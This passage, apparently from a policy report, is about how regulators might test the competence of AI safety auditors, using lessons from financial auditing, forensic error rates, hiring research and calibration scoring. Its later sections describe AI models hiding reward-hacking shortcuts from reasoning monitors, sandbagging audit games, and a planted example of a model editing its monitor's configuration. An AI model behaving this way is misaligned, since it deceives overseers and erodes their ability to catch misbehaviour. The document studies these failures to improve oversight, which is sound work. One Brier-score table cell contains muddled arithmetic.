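| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
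| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions this explanation. The combined Big Four rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, compared with the 14% or 17% that the earlier trend suggested. Chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the government agency that oversees the PCAOB had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication, so some may have been dropped at that stage. The post presents this as speculation, because the law keeps the process confidential.

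Some of the improvement is probably real. All six firms had already improved in 2024, and the PCAOB had published those results before most of the upheaval. But the longer record makes it hard to treat the rate as a measure of auditors' skill. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. Auditors may have become much worse in two years, or inspectors may have become stricter. The PCAOB could find out by mixing old audit files, with the dates removed, into each year's sample and checking whether its inspectors still graded them the same way.

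Even consistent inspectors would measure an auditor's care more than their accuracy. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on Deloitte that an audit deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. An auditor can reach the right opinion on thin evidence, or collect plenty of evidence and miss a fraud. Corrected accounts are closer to a known outcome, because they show publicly that the auditor approved figures the company now admits were wrong.

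Inspections still find many faults in the work of licensed professionals. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 39% of the audits it inspected across all firms in 2024. In 2025 its staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors look for risky audits, so these figures overstate how common the problems are, but members of an accredited profession with detailed rules carried out all of those audits.

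*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. Its inspectors could check, for instance, whether an auditor who accepted a company's claim about monitoring had read any of the transcripts the monitor had passed as safe. They would have a harder job than the PCAOB's inspectors, who have decades of agreed standards on what counts as enough evidence. AI companies also publish nothing like corrected accounts, so if an auditor wrongly accepts a claim that a model has no dangerous hidden abilities, the mistake may never come to light, or may do so only in a disaster.

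### Fingerprints, firearms and bite marks

Fingerprint examiners used to say that their method was infallible, or had a "zero error rate", as long as an experienced examiner applied it properly. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* traces this belief to the apparent uniqueness of fingerprints, examiners' own experience and long acceptance by the courts. The condition also protected the claim from refutation, because any mistake could be taken as proof that the examiner had not applied the method properly.

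Casework gave examiners little reason to doubt themselves. An examiner who matched a print to a suspect might see the suspect convicted and take the verdict as confirmation, even though the jury had relied on the match. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* reports that Murrie and colleagues asked 183 forensic examiners how often people in various forensic disciplines made mistakes. Some said false matches were impossible, while others put the rate for pattern evidence, such as fingerprints, as high as 50%. When asked, 79% could not give a source for their estimates.

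A 2009 National Academies report pointed out how little research supported claims like these. Researchers have since run more tests with prints of known origin. They pair a mark like those found at crime scenes with a clean print, taken either from the same person or from someone else, and ask an examiner to compare them. The examiner can declare a match, rule one out or call the comparison inconclusive. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* defines a false positive as a declared match between different people's prints, and a false negative as ruling out a match between prints from the same person.

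These tests showed that examiners were very good but not infallible. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* describes a test of 226 examiners on palm prints, in which the false positive rate was 0.7% and the false negative rate was 9.5%. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) gave 173 volunteers a similar test on bullets and cartridge cases in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*. For bullets, they estimated a false positive rate of 0.66% and a false negative rate of 2.87%. For cartridge cases, they estimated rates of 0.93% and 1.87%.

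A small number of the firearms examiners made most of the errors, so the average error rates are a poor guide to any one examiner. Each did about 50 comparisons. An examiner who is wrong 1% of the time has a 61% chance of completing 50 comparisons without a mistake, and one who is wrong 5% of the time has an 8% chance. A test of that length can identify many of the weak examiners but can't rank the good ones. The volunteers may also have been better than average, or more careful than they would be at work. And since examiners can avoid mistakes by calling every hard pair inconclusive, a low error rate means little unless the testers also report how often examiners did this.

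The Interpol review notes that examiners try harder to avoid false matches than missed ones. That makes sense in court, where a false match can send an innocent person to prison. An AI evaluator with the same habit would miss some dangerous abilities, because they would report one only when the evidence was overwhelming. Anyone who tests evaluators should therefore count missed dangers and false alarms separately, and decide beforehand which matters more.

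In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama argued that tests of this kind were the only way to establish whether a method based on human judgement works. It concluded that fingerprint comparison had passed, although with more errors than many jurors would expect. Bite-mark analysis, in which dentists match an injury to a suspect's teeth, fell far short. Its practitioners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. They too had long experience and had persuaded many courts, and a professional board had certified them since the 1970s, so a judge would have had trouble telling them from fingerprint examiners on those grounds.

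A large research literature is also no substitute for testing people. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* reports that fingerprint research has grown considerably, including work on lifting prints, searching databases and training newcomers, but treats much of this work as less relevant to whether examiners' decisions are sound. The literature on AI evaluation benchmarks and methods is also growing fast, but very little of it measures how often evaluators reach the wrong conclusion.

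Forensic testing suits frontier AI well in one respect, because researchers could make cases with known answers instead of waiting for wrongful convictions to come to light. Doing the same for AI is harder because nobody may know whether a real model is hiding an ability, whereas a fingerprint certainly came from somebody's finger. The results also go out of date faster because models change much more than fingerprints do. An evaluator who was good at reading transcripts from the models of 2024 may be much worse with today's.

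### A licence that few software engineers wanted

Software engineering faced the problem of pace long before frontier AI did. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. Supporters argued that software already controlled medical devices and power stations, so somebody should be answerable for it, as a licensed engineer is for a bridge. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licensing in 1999 because it thought that the field's knowledge was too immature and that a licence would assure the public of competence no exam could yet measure.

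American engineering boards introduced a national licensing exam for software engineers in 2013, despite critics who said the field was too immature, and dropped it in 2019, when fewer than 100 people had taken it. Most programmers could work without a licence, so few had any reason to sit the exam. Its failure therefore doesn't prove the critics right, and nobody learned whether those who passed wrote safer software.

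Information security relied on voluntary certificates instead. Many test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but some require candidates to break into a set of practice computers within about a day, which a candidate either manages or does not. The organisers can replace the computers when attack methods change, which is easier than revising a law that says what every practitioner must know.

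People who assess AI systems today disagree in similar ways. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on AI assurance, a general term for checking whether AI systems and their developers deserve trust. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need, how to apply it, and who should certify it. Some welcomed technical standards for their clarity, while others said standards can limit what an assessor looks at.

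### Whether known outcomes made the difference

The table compares the four histories. Bite-mark analysis has its own row because it turned out so differently from the rest of forensic science.

| Field | Who set the test | What it examined | How errors came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | State boards, then Flexner and the medical association | Written answers, then schools' facilities and entrance rules | Visits to schools and, much later, studies of death rates | About half the schools closed |
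| Financial auditing | Licensing boards and, after Enron, the PCAOB | Accounting knowledge, then the evidence in audit files | Bankruptcies, corrected accounts and inspections | Firms now face regular inspections with published results |
| Fingerprints and firearms | Researchers, some of them at the FBI | Decisions on samples of known origin | Researchers compared decisions with the right answers | Measured error rates undermined claims of infallibility |
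| Bite marks | The examiners' own board | Training and experience | Wrongful convictions and outside scientific reviews | The method lost its scientific standing |
| Software engineering | State engineering boards | General principles, in an exam | Software failures, which rarely point to one engineer | The boards dropped the exam |

These histories suggest that professions may have distinguished skill from confidence only where someone checked practitioners' judgements against known outcomes. Forensic science fits this hypothesis best. Fingerprint and bite-mark examiners were both confident, experienced and accepted in court, and only testing showed how much they differed in accuracy.

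Medicine is the main evidence against the claim that a profession can screen out incompetence only by checking its practitioners' answers against the right ones. Flexner did not check any diagnoses, yet closing medical schools seems to have removed many dangerous doctors. Auditing is also some evidence against the claim, since PCAOB inspectors find careless work without knowing whether the accounts were right. Software engineering provides little evidence either way because so few people took its licensing exam.

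A weaker claim fits the evidence better. Inspecting facilities and paperwork can expose people who lack proper training or have not done the work. Measuring how often a trained, confident practitioner is wrong requires knowing the right answers. Detecting performed expertise mostly requires this second kind of check, because a fluent adviser with a respectable career would pass most of Flexner's checks. However, four histories can't establish a general rule, and forensic science may have tested its practitioners first only because the right answers were easy to produce.

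### The case for and against early licensing

Groves and colleagues distinguish certification, which recognises a person's competence, from accreditation, which recognises an organisation's. A licence goes further because the law forbids people to do the work without one.

Flexner's argument for licensing doctors also applies to AI evaluators. He argued that the state had to guarantee a minimum standard because patients could not tell a Harvard graduate's skill from that of someone trained at a much weaker Boston college, even if they knew where each had trained. He added that a board that vouches for someone must be able to withdraw its approval. Companies already pay outsiders to assess their models, and without a licence to revoke, a regulator may be unable to stop an incompetent assessor from moving on to the next client. Deaths fell after the medical schools closed, which suggests that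 even a crude minimum standard can be worth having.

But medicine could lose practitioners and still have enough. Flexner thought Arkansas had three times as many doctors as it needed. Brundage and colleagues say that AI auditing must grow quickly, so a licence that excluded one good evaluator in five could leave important claims unexamined. A supporter of licensing could reply that a bad audit is worse than none, because it makes a company look safer than it is. That reply has some force only if the exam excludes bad auditors, which nobody has yet shown an exam can do.

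Licensing now would also mean choosing what to examine before the field agrees on it. Whichever group wrote the first syllabus would gain the kind of control that Abbott described, and licence holders would have a reason to defend the syllabus after it had gone out of date. The requirements might shut out capable people who lacked the money or contacts to meet them, as medicine's high school diploma requirement did. A licence might also make an untested method look reliable, as certification did for bite-mark analysis.

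For a field as young as AI evaluation, these objections outweigh the case for a general licence, but they are weaker against approvals that expire and cover only one kind of work. Groves and colleagues recommend certificates with separate tracks for different specialisms. Brundage and colleagues want tiered certificates with endorsements for particular subjects. They also note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true.

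A regulator could apply the same rule to people. It might approve evaluators to judge cyberattack tests once they pass a practical exam on current models. The approval would expire after a year, or sooner if a new generation of models made the exam obsolete. Anyone could take the exam, with or without a degree or a well-known referee. The regulator would publish how many dangers the candidates missed and how many false alarms they raised. If experienced evaluators did no better than newcomers, the regulator would have good reason to doubt the exam, the evaluators or both.

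## Testing people on tasks with known answers

A practical exam for evaluators is worth running only if practice makes people better at the work. It does in some occupations, but in others people with 20 years of experience do no better than beginners, though they are much more confident. AI evaluation includes both kinds of work.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition when they began working together, but they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Kahneman had run experiments in which intuition went wrong. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for skilled intuition. The work must contain valid cues, meaning signs reliably linked to what happens next, and people must have enough practice,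 with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they had used, some of which weren't in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts for years and found that they forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that the experts did poorly because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

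Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor often predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid, then felt their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An AI evaluator is more likely to be misled by a lack of feedback. If she clears a model and nobody examines it again, she won't hear of any mistakes and may conclude that she made none.

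Overseers also can't tell from an expert's confidence whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the pieces of a story fit together, even when each piece is weak.

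Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. AI evaluators' tasks probably differ from one another at least as much.

| Task | Are there reliable cues? | When does the evaluator learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
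| Finding out why a test run failed | Usually, in the logs | Within hours, after fixing the fault and running the test again |
| Getting past a model's safeguards | Yes, in how the model responds to each attempt | At once |
| Predicting the next model's score on an existing test | Some, in the scores of earlier models | Within months |
| Judging whether a model is hiding an ability | Nobody knows how reliable they are | Rarely, and perhaps never |
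| Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years | Probably weak ones | Too late to learn from |

An evaluator can become very good at the first two tasks through practice. She, or the board listening to her, may then wrongly extend the confidence this earns her to the last two. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, tend to refuse questions outside their competence. So it is a mildly good sign if an adviser says she can explain a failed test but can't estimate the probability of catastrophe.

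### How well hiring methods predict performance

Employers have tested job applicants for a century, and researchers have compared the results with how well people later did the job. They express the match as a correlation, called the method's validity, where 0 means the method predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. A widely cited 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put several methods at about 0.5. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that most of the true figures were considerably lower.

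The table uses the comparison in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same job-related questions and mark the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the job. In about one setting in ten, the true validity would fall below the "low end" figure. The last column converts the 2022 estimate into the chance that, of two random candidates, the one with the higher score would perform better, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

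| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

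Choosing the candidate with more years of experience is barely better than choosing at random. Even the best method picks the wrong one of two candidates more than a third of the time, which is a good reason to combine methods. Structured interviews are the most accurate on average, but their accuracy varies a lot between settings, presumably because some employers write much better questions than others.

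The estimates fell mainly because of a dispute about range restriction. Suppose a company hires only people who did very well on a test. Its employees all have similar scores, so the test predicts differences in their work less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested existing staff, whom employers had usually hired by some other method. Sackett and colleagues argued that these people's scores had lost little of their range, and that earlier reviewers had been wrong to apply the same large adjustment to them.

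Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) replied in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that a lack of information about restriction doesn't mean there was no restriction. They pointed out that employees' scores on cognitive tests typically spread only about 70% as widely as applicants' scores. They also quoted a 1984 review that found similar correlations in studies of applicants and of existing staff. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues quoted the rest of the review's sentence, which reported lower correlations where employers had used the test to hire. For cognitive tests, the correlations were 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 among applicants hired without using the test, and 0.26 among those hired with it.

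That reply is convincing on the 1984 review, but it doesn't justify the ranking. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the ranking "flawed and misleading" because it adjusts some methods for range restriction and not others. An overseer therefore shouldn't prefer a knowledge test to a work sample just because its estimate is higher (0.40 versus 0.33). The dispute matters less when deciding whether to test at all, since both sets of estimates put all three job-specific methods far above years of experience.

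A more serious problem for AI safety is that these figures measure how well hiring methods predict supervisors' ratings, as Sackett and colleagues acknowledge. A supervisor who can't tell genuine from performed expertise may rate a fluent performer highly, and a hiring method that favoured performers would then appear to work.

Job-specific tests can also favour people who have had better chances to learn the job. White candidates outscored Black candidates by an average of 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.54 on job knowledge tests, compared with 0.23 in structured interviews. A regulator could publish practice material and let people retake the test, because studying raises scores on these tests more readily than it changes general ability or personality.

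### Letting specialists decide who is qualified

Applicants for US government jobs have often rated their own skills on a questionnaire, and personnel staff have used the ratings to decide who was qualified. The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) describes two trials of a different method, both for information technology jobs. Specialists in the work decided what the job required, read two or three pages of each applicant's work history, and interviewed promising applicants by phone. Applicants had to pass two interviews, which tested different levels of knowledge, before personnel staff put them on the list from which managers chose.

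| Department and method | Applicants found qualified | Applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services, usual method | 124 (51%) | 3 |
| Health and Human Services, specialists | 36 (22%) | 7 |
| Interior, usual method | 73 (95%) | 0 |
| Interior, specialists | 25 (11%) | 13 |

The Interior Department's usual method had passed nearly everyone, and managers had then hired nobody. That comparison comes from one earlier hiring round, so the true difference may be smaller. Later rounds at other agencies were also selective. By 2022 the U.S. Digital Service had counted 17 rounds with 6,450 applicants. Specialists found 933 (14%) of them qualified, managers selected 406 of those, and 274 accepted.

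These numbers show that managers liked the shorter lists, but the trials didn't track whether the people selected did the job better. The method is also slow and labour-intensive. More than 100 to 200 applications would overwhelm a team of eight to ten specialists, so both departments closed applications on the day they reached 100, which took two days. The U.S. Digital Service admitted that this favoured the quickest applicants and those with advance notice. In a field as small and well connected as AI safety, these applicants would mostly be insiders.

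### Invented terms

The Interior Department's 95% shows that applicants can exaggerate when they rate themselves. An overclaiming test measures this exaggeration directly by asking candidates which terms they know from a list that includes some made-up ones. Delroy Paulhus and other psychologists developed the modern version around 2003.

Suppose an AI safety list has 20 real terms and ten invented ones. Ana claims to know 16 of the real terms and one invented term. Ben claims 18 real terms and seven invented ones. On an ordinary familiarity survey, such as the one Field gave to machine-learning researchers, Ben would look better informed. A simple correction subtracts the share of invented terms a person claims from the share of real ones:

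- Ana: 80% − 10% = 70%
- Ben: 90% − 70% = 20%

Ben's claim to know a real term is now very weak evidence that he knows it, because he says much the same about made-up terms.

The test detects people who claim knowledge they lack, whether from dishonesty or from a vague feeling of having heard the words before, but not people who lack judgement. Like Field's survey, it can favour a performer who has memorised a glossary over an evaluator who knows the same things by other names. The examiner also has to choose the invented terms carefully. "Diffuse sandbagging" sounds made up but appears in Anthropic's risk report, and an expert could reasonably guess its meaning from "sandbagging". Asking candidates to define a few of the terms they claim to know can solve part of this problem.

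The test takes only a few minutes, so a regulator could use it to decide whose self-ratings to ignore, but it is a poor basis for hiring.

### Scoring confidence

Evaluators can rarely answer with a definite yes or no. One might say that a model probably can't carry out an attack, and the overseer has to know how much to trust that judgement. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for judgements stated as probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave each statement and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

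In a hypothetical test, three advisers each estimate the probability that each of ten statements is true. The statements, such as "The model got past the login page in more than half of its runs," are about finished evaluations whose results are not yet public. Six are true and four are false.

| Adviser's answers | Penalty for the six true statements | Penalty for the four false statements | Brier score |
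|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% every time | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 | 4 × 0.16 would apply only if she had said 40%; at 60% it is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44 | 0.24 |
| 80% for the true ones, 30% for the false ones | 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 | 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 | 0.06 |

The first adviser sounds the most decisive but does worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. The second is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the statements she rated 60% likely were true, but she can't tell the true statements from the false ones. The third is somewhat too cautious but by far the most useful.

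The score can be split to show why:

Brier score = miscalibration + difficulty − discrimination

Difficulty depends only on the share of true statements, so here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for everyone. The first adviser adds 0.09 for miscalibration and subtracts nothing. The second neither adds nor subtracts anything. The third adds 0.06 for being too cautious but subtracts 0.24, the maximum, for separating true statements from false ones. A regulator that judged its advisers only on calibration would choose the second.

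Ten statements are too few to rely on. Suppose one adviser gets 80% of true-or-false questions right in the long run and another gets 60%. On a ten-question test, the weaker adviser will match or beat the stronger one about 22% of the time. With 100 questions, that happens about once in 1,000 tests. The adviser who always says 90% would also have scored an impressive 0.09 if the examiner had happened to draw nine true statements instead of six.

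Many safety questions are about quantities, such as how many hours outside testers will need to get past a safeguard. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a way to weight experts' answers to such questions. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the examiner knows. For each question, she gives a low number that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle estimate, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If her probabilities are accurate, then out of 20 true values, about one should fall below her low number, nine between the low number and the middle estimate, nine between the middle estimate and the high number, and one above the high number.

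Suppose a careful expert's counts are two, eight, nine and one. A mismatch at least that large would arise by chance about 83% of the time, so her accuracy score is 0.83. An overconfident expert gives narrow ranges, and her counts are six, four, four and six. A mismatch at least that large would arise by chance about once in 700,000 times. Cooke calculates each expert's weight by multiplying this accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Even if the overconfident expert's ranges were three times as informative, she would have practically no influence on the combined estimate. The method usually gives a weight of zero to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

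Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who answer correctly and admit how unsure they are, regardless of their reputation. It assumes that people who do well on the questions with known answers will also do well on the question the overseer needs answered. That is reasonable if both are about cyberattack tests, but much less reasonable if the examiner asks about last month's test results and then uses the weights to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

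### Planting errors for auditors to find

Auditors mostly examine material that other people have produced, so an examiner can test them on the same kind of work. In a seeded-error test, the examiner plants faults in the material and sees which ones the candidate finds.

The file might contain a company's claim that its monitor caught 96% of staged sabotage over three months, along with logs, a test report and 50 transcripts. The examiner could plant these faults:

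- The logs show no monitoring at all for nine days.
- The 96% leaves out every case in which the monitor crashed.
- The testers staged the sabotage with an older and weaker model than the one the company now uses.
- In one transcript that the monitor passed as safe, the model edits the file that controls what the monitor can see.

A fluent candidate could talk about any of these problems in general, but to find them she has to read the logs, check a denominator and follow what a model did line by line. Some files should contain no planted fault, or a candidate could pass by objecting to everything. The examiner should count missed faults and false alarms separately, as in the error-rate studies of fingerprint analysis. Candidates can also estimate the probability that each file contains a serious fault, and the examiner can score those estimates with Brier's formula.

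Candidates should have the same access as a real auditor, including the chance to ask the company for more. Overseers can also learn about candidates' expertise from their requests. For example, someone who asks for the transcripts that the monitor did not flag understands how monitors fail.

In a harder version, the examiner would plant the fault in a model instead of a file, but would first need to know that good evaluators can find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged five models whose faults the examiners knew. The evaluators got one right at first and two on a later attempt. A candidate who failed a test that hard might be no worse than anyone else in the field. So before using any test with planted faults to hire, a regulator should try it on experienced evaluators, well-read outsiders and current models.

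Regulators could also plant faults in the ordinary work of auditors they have already approved, without saying which files are tests, because people take more care when they know they are being tested. The regulators would have to reveal each planted fault before the auditor signed anything, so that a fictional fault did not end up in a real opinion.

### What a pass is worth

In the earlier example, 180 of the 540 certificate holders could do the job, so a certificate raised the chance that an applicant was competent to one in three. Suppose all 540 holders take a seeded-error test that 80% of the competent ones and 10% of the others pass.

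| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Not competent | 36 | 324 | 360 |
| Total | 180 | 360 | 540 |

Of the 180 people who pass, 144 (80%) are competent. The regulator also loses 36 competent candidates, a tenth of those who fail, so a second attempt with new material would be worth offering.

Nobody has shown that a test of AI auditors can reach those pass rates, but we can estimate how long such a test would need to be. Suppose competent auditors find each planted fault 70% of the time, other candidates find it 40% of the time, and each fault is found or missed independently of the rest. With ten faults and a pass mark of six, 85% of the competent candidates and 17% of the others would pass. With 15 faults and a pass mark of nine, 87% and 10% would pass. The 15-fault test would probably take each candidate a full day, and building the files would take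 much more work.

Leaked answers would quickly make these tests unreliable, as they did in American medical licensing. If 30% of incompetent candidates had seen the answers, 37% of incompetent candidates would pass instead of 10%, and only 52% of everyone who passed would be competent. A regulator would need a large stock of files and would have to retire each one after a few uses.

### When AI can do the test

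A candidate can also give the file to a language model. As with interviews, the regulator could ban devices from the main test and examine the use of models in a second exercise, where every candidate receives an AI-written review of the file. The review would contain some correct findings and one false one, and it would miss a serious fault, so candidates who merely repeated it would fail.

Theoretical computer scientists face a similar problem with research papers. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, says that people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. For its 2027 conference, STOC therefore requires a video for each paper in which at least one author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for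 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. The author must appear on screen, and AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The rule reflects the fact that a correct paper no longer proves that its authors understand it. But a recording is a weak check, because a speaker can rehearse a model-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand none of it. The organisers call their new policies experiments and will not announce their decisions until February 2027. The video did not deter many people. The public list shows that STOC received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

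A regulator with a few dozen candidates can examine each one more closely than a conference with 1,665 papers can. After the seeded-error test, an examiner could spend 20 minutes asking each candidate how they found a fault, what else they suspected and what would have changed their mind. Someone who had copied the finding from a model or a leaked answer sheet would probably struggle by the second or third question.

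### Narrow tasks and mistaken examiners

Passing a test shows expertise only in the kind of work tested. An auditor who finds every fault in a set of monitoring logs may have no idea whether a biological weapons test was realistic. Regulators will be tempted to apply the result to other work, because good tests are expensive and the hardest safety questions have no known answers to test against. If expertise is as task-specific as Kahneman and Klein think, an approval should list the tasks the person has passed, and a board should ask to see that list before relying on the person's opinion about anything else.

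Examiners make mistakes too. They may plant 15 faults in a file, overlook a sixteenth that was there from the start, and then count it as a false alarm when the best candidate reports it. Examiners' knowledge can also go out of date, as Collins's did, and with AI models that could happen within a year. To catch such errors, a second examiner can review every unexpected finding without knowing who reported it. If several strong candidates report the same fault that isn't on the answer sheet, the examiners should recheck the file before marking anyone down.

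## Checking the safety claim instead of the speaker

An overseer has to examine a safety claim as well as the people who present it, because an auditor who has passed every test can still be wrong about a particular claim, and an adviser who knows only the vocabulary may repeat a sound one. Outsiders can do some of this themselves, because they can often see how the parts of a claim fit together even when they can't judge the technical details.

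### Taking a claim apart

Engineers in dangerous industries present their safety claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted each operator to show the regulator why its platform was safe, instead of just following a list of rules.

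An overseer can ask to see four parts of a safety case separately: the claim, the evidence, the argument that connects them, and the assumptions. The company whose monitor caught 96% of staged sabotage claims that the risk of sabotage by its models is low, and its evidence is the 96%. It argues that the monitor would probably catch a model attempting sabotage, and that staff would then stop the model before it did serious harm. This assumes, among other things, that real sabotage resembles the staged kind, that the monitor covers everything the model does, and that somebody acts on the alarms. A board may hear only the claim and the most impressive piece of evidence, although the case is often most likely to fail because one of its assumptions is false.

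Five questions help to expose a weak case. The table gives two possible answers to each from this company.

| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| What threat does the claim assume? | "Sabotage." | "A model that knows about the monitor and tries to slip a flaw into our safety code." |
| What did you test? | "Our monitoring system." | "400 staged attempts, spread over 12 kinds of task." |
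| How hard did the testers try? | "We did extensive red-teaming." | "Four outside specialists spent six weeks trying to get past the monitor, and they could read its instructions." |
| Is the tested system the one you use? | "It's the same model." | "The model, its tools and the monitor's settings are all the same, and we repeat the trial when any of them changes." |
| What result would have changed your conclusion? | "We would have taken any problem seriously." | "We decided beforehand not to use the model if the monitor caught less than 90%." |

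Someone performing expertise could give every answer in the middle column without knowing anything about the trial. The last question is especially useful to a director with no technical training. If the company would have called the model safe whatever the trial showed, its verdict adds no evidence that the model is safe.

### What fell by 61%

Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program might rewrite the test that checks it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to this written reasoning, and open discussion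 of shortcuts fell by 61%.

An adviser who had heard only that figure might tell a board, "Google has cut reward hacking by 61%, so penalising bad reasoning clearly improves alignment." The adviser would be using the terms correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion.

A competent adviser would first ask what had fallen by 61%. It was the frequency of words related to hacking in the model's reasoning, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the same period, features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.

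The adviser would then ask how often the model took a shortcut without mentioning it. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. The table shows what this would mean for a model that began with 100 shortcuts, if the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. The table is a simplification, because Google measured features associated with shortcuts, not the shortcuts themselves.

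| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these numbers, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The 61% figure is much larger because it is based on word counts, which also fall when a model mentions a shortcut once instead of five times.

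Next, the adviser would want to know whether something else in the training could have caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts. Google compared the run with a similar one in which it had hidden the model's reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from a single comparison.

The adviser would also ask whether the result applies to the model that Google released. The run was small and was not part of any production model, so a board can't conclude that Gemini 4 Argon hides 36.4% of its shortcuts. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that penalising what a model writes can remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise models' written reasoning.

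A regulator can find questions to ask just by reading the contents page of Google's report. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a heading for "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", but the chapter on cybersecurity has no such heading. Google may have covered the subject under another heading, and the regulator could find out with one email, without needing to understand either chapter.

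### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can report every test result accurately and still mislead a board about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from a part or a simplified version of it, and they describe four kinds.

Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. AI companies also run research models, early versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, an audit of only Anthropic's public chatbot would miss the internal use that the company considers the larger risk.

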